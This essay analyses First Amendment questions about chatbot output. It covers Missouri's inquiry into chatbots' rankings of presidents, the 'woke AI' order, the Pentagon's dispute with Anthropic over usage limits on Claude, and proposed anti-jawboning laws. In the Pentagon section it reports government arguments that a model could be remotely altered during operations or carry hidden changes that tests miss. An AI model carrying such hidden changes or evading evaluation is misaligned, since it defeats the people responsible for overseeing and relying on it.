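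In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers described the core issue as whether the model was a defective product. Bailey's use of consumer law rests on a similar view of the ranking.

FIRE replies that a model learns what is hateful from its developers' training choices, not on its own, so FIRE sees no constitutional difference between a language model and the simpler algorithm that Barrett would protect. FIRE quotes a 2025 ruling on video games for support, but that judge relied on the fact that the games produced words and images "its human creators intended". The dispute over chatbots is about whether their developers intend the answers in that sense.

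Barthold's better reply is that the First Amendment has never required such precision. In *Hurley*, the Court protected a parade even though its organisers admitted many groups and conveyed no single message. Barthold adds that Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land, and that a librarian doesn't know every opinion on the shelves. The library is the closer comparison, because Pollock saw the finished canvas before he showed it. Barthold answers the product argument by pointing out that books and films are products too. He would ask whether some person made a choice somewhere along the chain and whether the result is expressive. The first condition excludes almost nothing, so protection would depend almost entirely on whether the result is expressive.

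Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel. She said that some of the things developers do to create chatbots are expressive but "a lot of them are not", and that the difficulty is telling which are which. That requires evidence about how a company built its system. A group of youth organisations opposed an early dismissal in *Garcia* for the same reason, according to Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). FIRE, by contrast, told Conway that she faced a pure question of law. Iorio's approach suits the Missouri dispute better, because the evidence on the ranking differs from one chatbot to the next.

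The same instruction put Trump first on some chatbots and last on others, so the user's words did not determine the result. The difference must come from the systems, what they found on the web, or chance, and only the first clearly involves a developer's choices. Copilot's refusal to rank anyone looks most like an editorial decision, since a company could easily adopt a rule against such rankings. MRC can hardly claim the answers as its own expression, since it published them to condemn them.

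Bailey's accusation, if true, would strengthen OpenAI's free-speech defense. If his office had found an instruction at OpenAI to rank Trump low, the ranking would have carried out a deliberate human choice, and OpenAI would have had the protection that Barrett described, even if Missouri could still punish it for advertising neutrality. If the ranking was an accident of training, OpenAI has a weaker claim that it was the company's own speech, but the charge that OpenAI deceived customers by slanting its chatbot is also weaker.

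The readers' claim is the most secure of the three for FIRE's purposes. It protects a Missourian who wants ChatGPT's answer, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended that answer. After *Murthy*, that reader would struggle to sue, but under Conway's approach OpenAI could assert the reader's rights itself.

### Whether "nothing would stop" officials

FIRE warns in its essay on the Missouri letters that if courts leave AI output unprotected, "nothing would stop government officials from just mandating outputs". On the FIRE podcast, Cohn gave the example of an order forbidding AI models to mention the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. EFF, a digital-rights group that also filed a brief in *Garcia*, fears a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration.

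How far the warning holds depends on the court's reasoning. If a judge decided only that developers do not speak through their models' answers, users could still challenge the order Cohn imagined, as the addressee did in *Lamont*. Conway's reasoning would leave them worse off, because she treated users as having a right to the output only if it was speech.

The rule against compelled speech would still block the crudest mandates. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate. Although the plate was not his own speech, the law made him carry the state's message. An order requiring ChatGPT to call Trump the best recent president on antisemitism would have the same defect, because officials would have written the message. The order would also need legal authority, and the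 MMPA gives Missouri's attorney general no power to write a chatbot's answers.

A vaguer mandate would be harder to challenge. A legislature could require chatbots to be "accurate" on political subjects and let an attorney general decide what that means. No official would have dictated specific wording, and the majority in *Moody* said that a business that isn't engaged in expression itself can't object to hosting what others say. FIRE therefore exaggerates in saying "nothing", but the remaining safeguards would be weakest against the kind of complaint Bailey made, that a political judgement was factually wrong.

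## Other government pressure on AI companies and the laws FIRE supports

FIRE was worried about government interference with AI before Bailey wrote his letters. Its president, Greg Lukianoff, warned a House subcommittee in February 2024 that regulatory overreach could limit AI's value as a tool for discovering knowledge. Federal officials have since gone further than Bailey did, first with a rule about which chatbots the government may buy and then with a ban on one company.

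### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Bailey's letters, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers who want federal contracts must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

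Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of several AI companies that month and urged them to resist. He argued that the order unconstitutionally pressured companies, because those seeking federal money would have a reason to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration.

The government has a good answer to Markey's objection for its own purchases, since an agency that wants a chatbot to summarise reports may ask for one without a political slant. The objection has more force if a company sells the same model to everyone, because it may find it cheaper to change the public version too. The Supreme Court held in *Umbehr* (1996) that officials may not deny someone a benefit for exercising free speech, even if that person had no right to the benefit. FIRE later relied on that rule in the Anthropic case. Under the rule, agencies could probably specify how their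 own chatbots should behave, but they would have a weak case for dropping a company because its public chatbot had insulted the president.

### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

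In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.

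Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal papers on 3 March.

Congress created the power behind that designation in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems. The statute, section 3252 of title 10, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. It allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from work on those systems, but not to stop defence contractors from dealing with that supplier on unrelated business.

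### The two arguments in FIRE's brief

Anthropic sued on 9 March. FIRE (2026) supported the company in an amicus brief of 17 June, together with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The coalition was politically mixed, as Cato is libertarian and Chamber of Progress is a tech-industry group that describes its aims as progressive.

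FIRE first argues in its brief that Anthropic's design choices are expressive. Anthropic's staff choose Claude's training data and train the model to judge its own answers against written principles, which the company calls Claude's constitution. FIRE argues that the usage policy reinforces those choices, so demanding that Anthropic lift the limits would compel speech by requiring it to change what Claude will say, analyse or refuse. FIRE cites *Moody* and the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision on social media feeds, as well as a March 2026 ruling that applied First Amendment scrutiny to claims by xAI.

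This argument fits the Pentagon dispute less well than the Missouri inquiry. A ranking of presidents is a statement about politics, while the two disputed limits were contract terms about what a customer could do with Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A drone maker that forbids police to arm its drones has made a moral choice, but the drone's flight isn't the maker's speech. FIRE's example is a system that picks targets, selects weapons and launches missiles without human involvement. Some of that system's output is text, but the strike matters most. FIRE's argument would be stronger if the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to give different answers.

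The second argument is that officials retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, which the government may not do. This argument does not depend on what Claude's output is. FIRE thought officials had openly admitted the retaliation. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and promised to switch to a "more patriotic service". His under secretary, Emil Michael, complained in the official justification that Anthropic had chosen to "publicly spat" with the department. FIRE also cited *Bantam Books*, arguing that other companies would keep quiet after seeing Anthropic punished.

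### The government's position

The government told Lin that the case was about a contract and involved no speech. Its main evidence was a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" in the hands of a hostile company. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

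The worry about real-time permission is reasonable, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's approval during a battle. But that is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic accepted the department was free to do. The sabotage claim was harder to defend, because Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. The government stopped pressing the point.

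The government's lawyers argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes that tests would miss. According to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), they told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them like hardware. This is a real problem with language models, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other. It said Anthropic was different because the government had lost trust in the company.

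### What Judge Lin decided

Lin had temporarily blocked the measures in March. On 27 August 2026 she gave Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without trial, on most of its claims. For the First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still defeat this claim by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

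The speech she relied on was Amodei's essay, interview and public statements, and what Anthropic had told the department about its limits. When the government replied that this was all part of a contract negotiation, she cited *Vullo*, in which the justices had rejected a similar attempt to treat pressure on business relationships as unrelated to speech.

Her evidence of motive came largely from the officials themselves. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology in the same posts that announced the punishment, a day after Amodei's statement. The department had worked under the usage limits for two years and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance during that time. Nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the argument became public. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

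The weak point in Anthropic's retaliation claim is that the company was both refusing a government demand and criticising it. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, described the claim as covering both, since Anthropic said the government had punished it for expressing its concerns and for sticking to them. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) separated the two, arguing that punishing someone for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing speech, but that the officials' insults came close to an admission that Anthropic's views were part of the reason.

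Lin answered that the private talks stayed polite and nearly succeeded while the public punishment went ahead. This is good evidence that the refusal alone did not cause the punishment. The breadth of the measures is better evidence, because banning Claude from agencies with no security role did nothing to protect military systems, and neither did stopping a contractor from using it for unrelated work.

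Lin did not decide whether Claude's output is speech. In a footnote she left aside Anthropic's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination, and her retaliation ruling did not depend on FIRE's first argument. Writing for EFF, Guariglia (2026) acknowledged in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin had left open whether a company's choices about how people use its technology are protected speech. FIRE's side won on the part of its brief that would apply equally to a company whose products have nothing to do with speech.

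### The parallel case in Washington

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge that designation separately in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, where FIRE and the same four groups also filed briefs. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war.

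On 25 September, a month after Lin's ruling, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under the 2018 act. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted constitutionally. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

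The two rulings are in tension but do not strictly contradict each other. The Washington case was about excluding Claude from the department's own supply chain. Lin was also judging Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, both much harder to justify on security grounds. The panel's decision still hurts FIRE's position because it shows that a court can defer to the military in much the same dispute, even after officials have insulted the company's politics.

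Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. ABC News reported that the government was expected to challenge her August ruling as well.

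### How the Pentagon's pressure compares with Missouri's

| | Missouri, 2025 | The Pentagon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied the pressure | A state attorney general | The president and the secretary of war |
| What they aimed at | Chatbots' ranking of presidents, through requests for explanations and records | Two contractual limits on military use of Claude |
| Penalty | None | A ban across federal agencies, a ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and two formal designations |
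| The company's response | No known public reply | A public refusal and two lawsuits |

The threat is much easier to prove in the Pentagon's case than in Bailey's. Hegseth set a deadline, named a punishment and carried it out, while any threat from Bailey was only implied.

Bailey had less excuse than the Pentagon for concerning himself with the product. The Pentagon was a customer asking about its own use of Claude, while Missouri was using its power over businesses to question the political answers that chatbots gave the public. If Hegseth had just bought from another company, FIRE would have had a much weaker case against him than it has against Bailey.

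Anthropic's victory is also of limited help to a company in OpenAI's position. Lin was protecting human speech, because Amodei wrote and spoke for himself. The only speech Bailey complained about was the chatbots' output, and Lin did not decide whether such output is protected.

The stakes help explain why Anthropic fought. It told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. A company that receives a letter like Bailey's has far less to lose by staying quiet than Anthropic did.

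### Disclosure under the SMART Act

FIRE supports two kinds of law against jawboning. The first would make officials disclose their contacts with online services. Under FIRE's model bill, the *Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act*, the White House budget office would have to publish each contact within 72 hours. The rule would cover federal employees and contractors who communicate with a service about how it treats content, including its general policies. The public would see any written message, the content at issue, the reason for the contact and the official's legal authority.

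Disclosure would help most with the kind of private pressure that Missouri accused the Biden administration of applying. It might also have helped the users in *Murthy* connect a particular official's request to the removal of a particular post. But the model bill exempts the president and vice president, so Trump could privately ask a company to change its chatbot without having to publish the request.

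The model bill does not mention AI, but it covers any "interactive computer service". That term comes from Section 230, which defines it broadly enough that a chatbot website probably qualifies.

### Lawsuits under the JAWBONE Act

The second approach would let people sue. U.S. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* (S. 4749) in June 2026, and the Senate referred it to committee. FIRE endorsed the bill, which would forbid federal agencies and officials from coercing broadcasters, online services or AI providers into changing content. That includes coercing AI providers into adding, altering or removing what their systems generate.

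The bill defines "coerce" broadly, to cover taking an unfavourable action, threatening one or implying that one is possible. Judges would consider the official's tone, authority over the company and any mention of adverse consequences, much as the Second Circuit did in *Vullo*. They would also consider whether the message was private, disclaimed legal force or was meant to help the company obey existing law, and whether the company then acted against its own policies.

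Anyone harmed could seek compensation, legal costs and a court order. The bill also tries to make it easier to prove standing, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed to do. If the government asked a judge to dismiss a case for lack of standing, the judge could first allow up to 30 days of limited evidence-gathering and extend it once by the same length. Congress cannot remove the constitutional requirement of a concrete injury, but plaintiffs would have a better chance of finding evidence of one.

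The bill names AI providers, but it protects only "information", which it defines as lawful expression that the First Amendment protects. If courts decide that a chatbot's answers are not protected speech, officials could argue that the ban on coercion does not cover them. An official could escape liability if a court agreed that the speech was unprotected, but not merely by believing that it was.

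The bill also exempts an agency's directions about its own use of an AI system, so Hegseth could still have told Anthropic what the Pentagon wanted from Claude. His ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic is harder to fit within that exemption, but Anthropic would have to show that he meant to change Claude's content and not just Anthropic's contract.

The JAWBONE Act would create a slower disclosure system than FIRE's. Agencies would report their contacts at least every 120 days, and a public website would carry summaries. AI companies could also use the website to file complaints, which would go to the agency's inspector general and Congress.

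### What either law would have done about Bailey

Neither law would have applied to Bailey, because both bind only federal officials. Even if the SMART Act had covered him, it would have revealed nothing new about the letters, since his office announced them itself. The JAWBONE Act would have given state attorneys general a new power to sue federal officials on behalf of their residents, so Bailey could have used it to bring a case like Missouri's against the Biden administration while sending the same letters to OpenAI.

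People can already sue state officials for constitutional violations under a federal civil rights law of 1871, as the NRA did in *Vullo*. The plaintiff in such a suit has to prove the violation, whereas the JAWBONE Act would make a federal official prove that his action was part of a lawful investigation or fell under another exception. If the Act had applied to him, Bailey would have claimed the exception for lawful investigations. To qualify, he would also have had to show that his letters did not violate the First Amendment, and he and FIRE disagree about whether they did.

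FIRE has also called for state-level versions of these protections. A Missouri disclosure law would have added little in this case unless Bailey's office had contacted the companies privately. A Missouri law modelled on the JAWBONE Act could have made more difference because state courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. A ChatGPT user in Missouri might have had standing in state court, even though the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked it in federal court.
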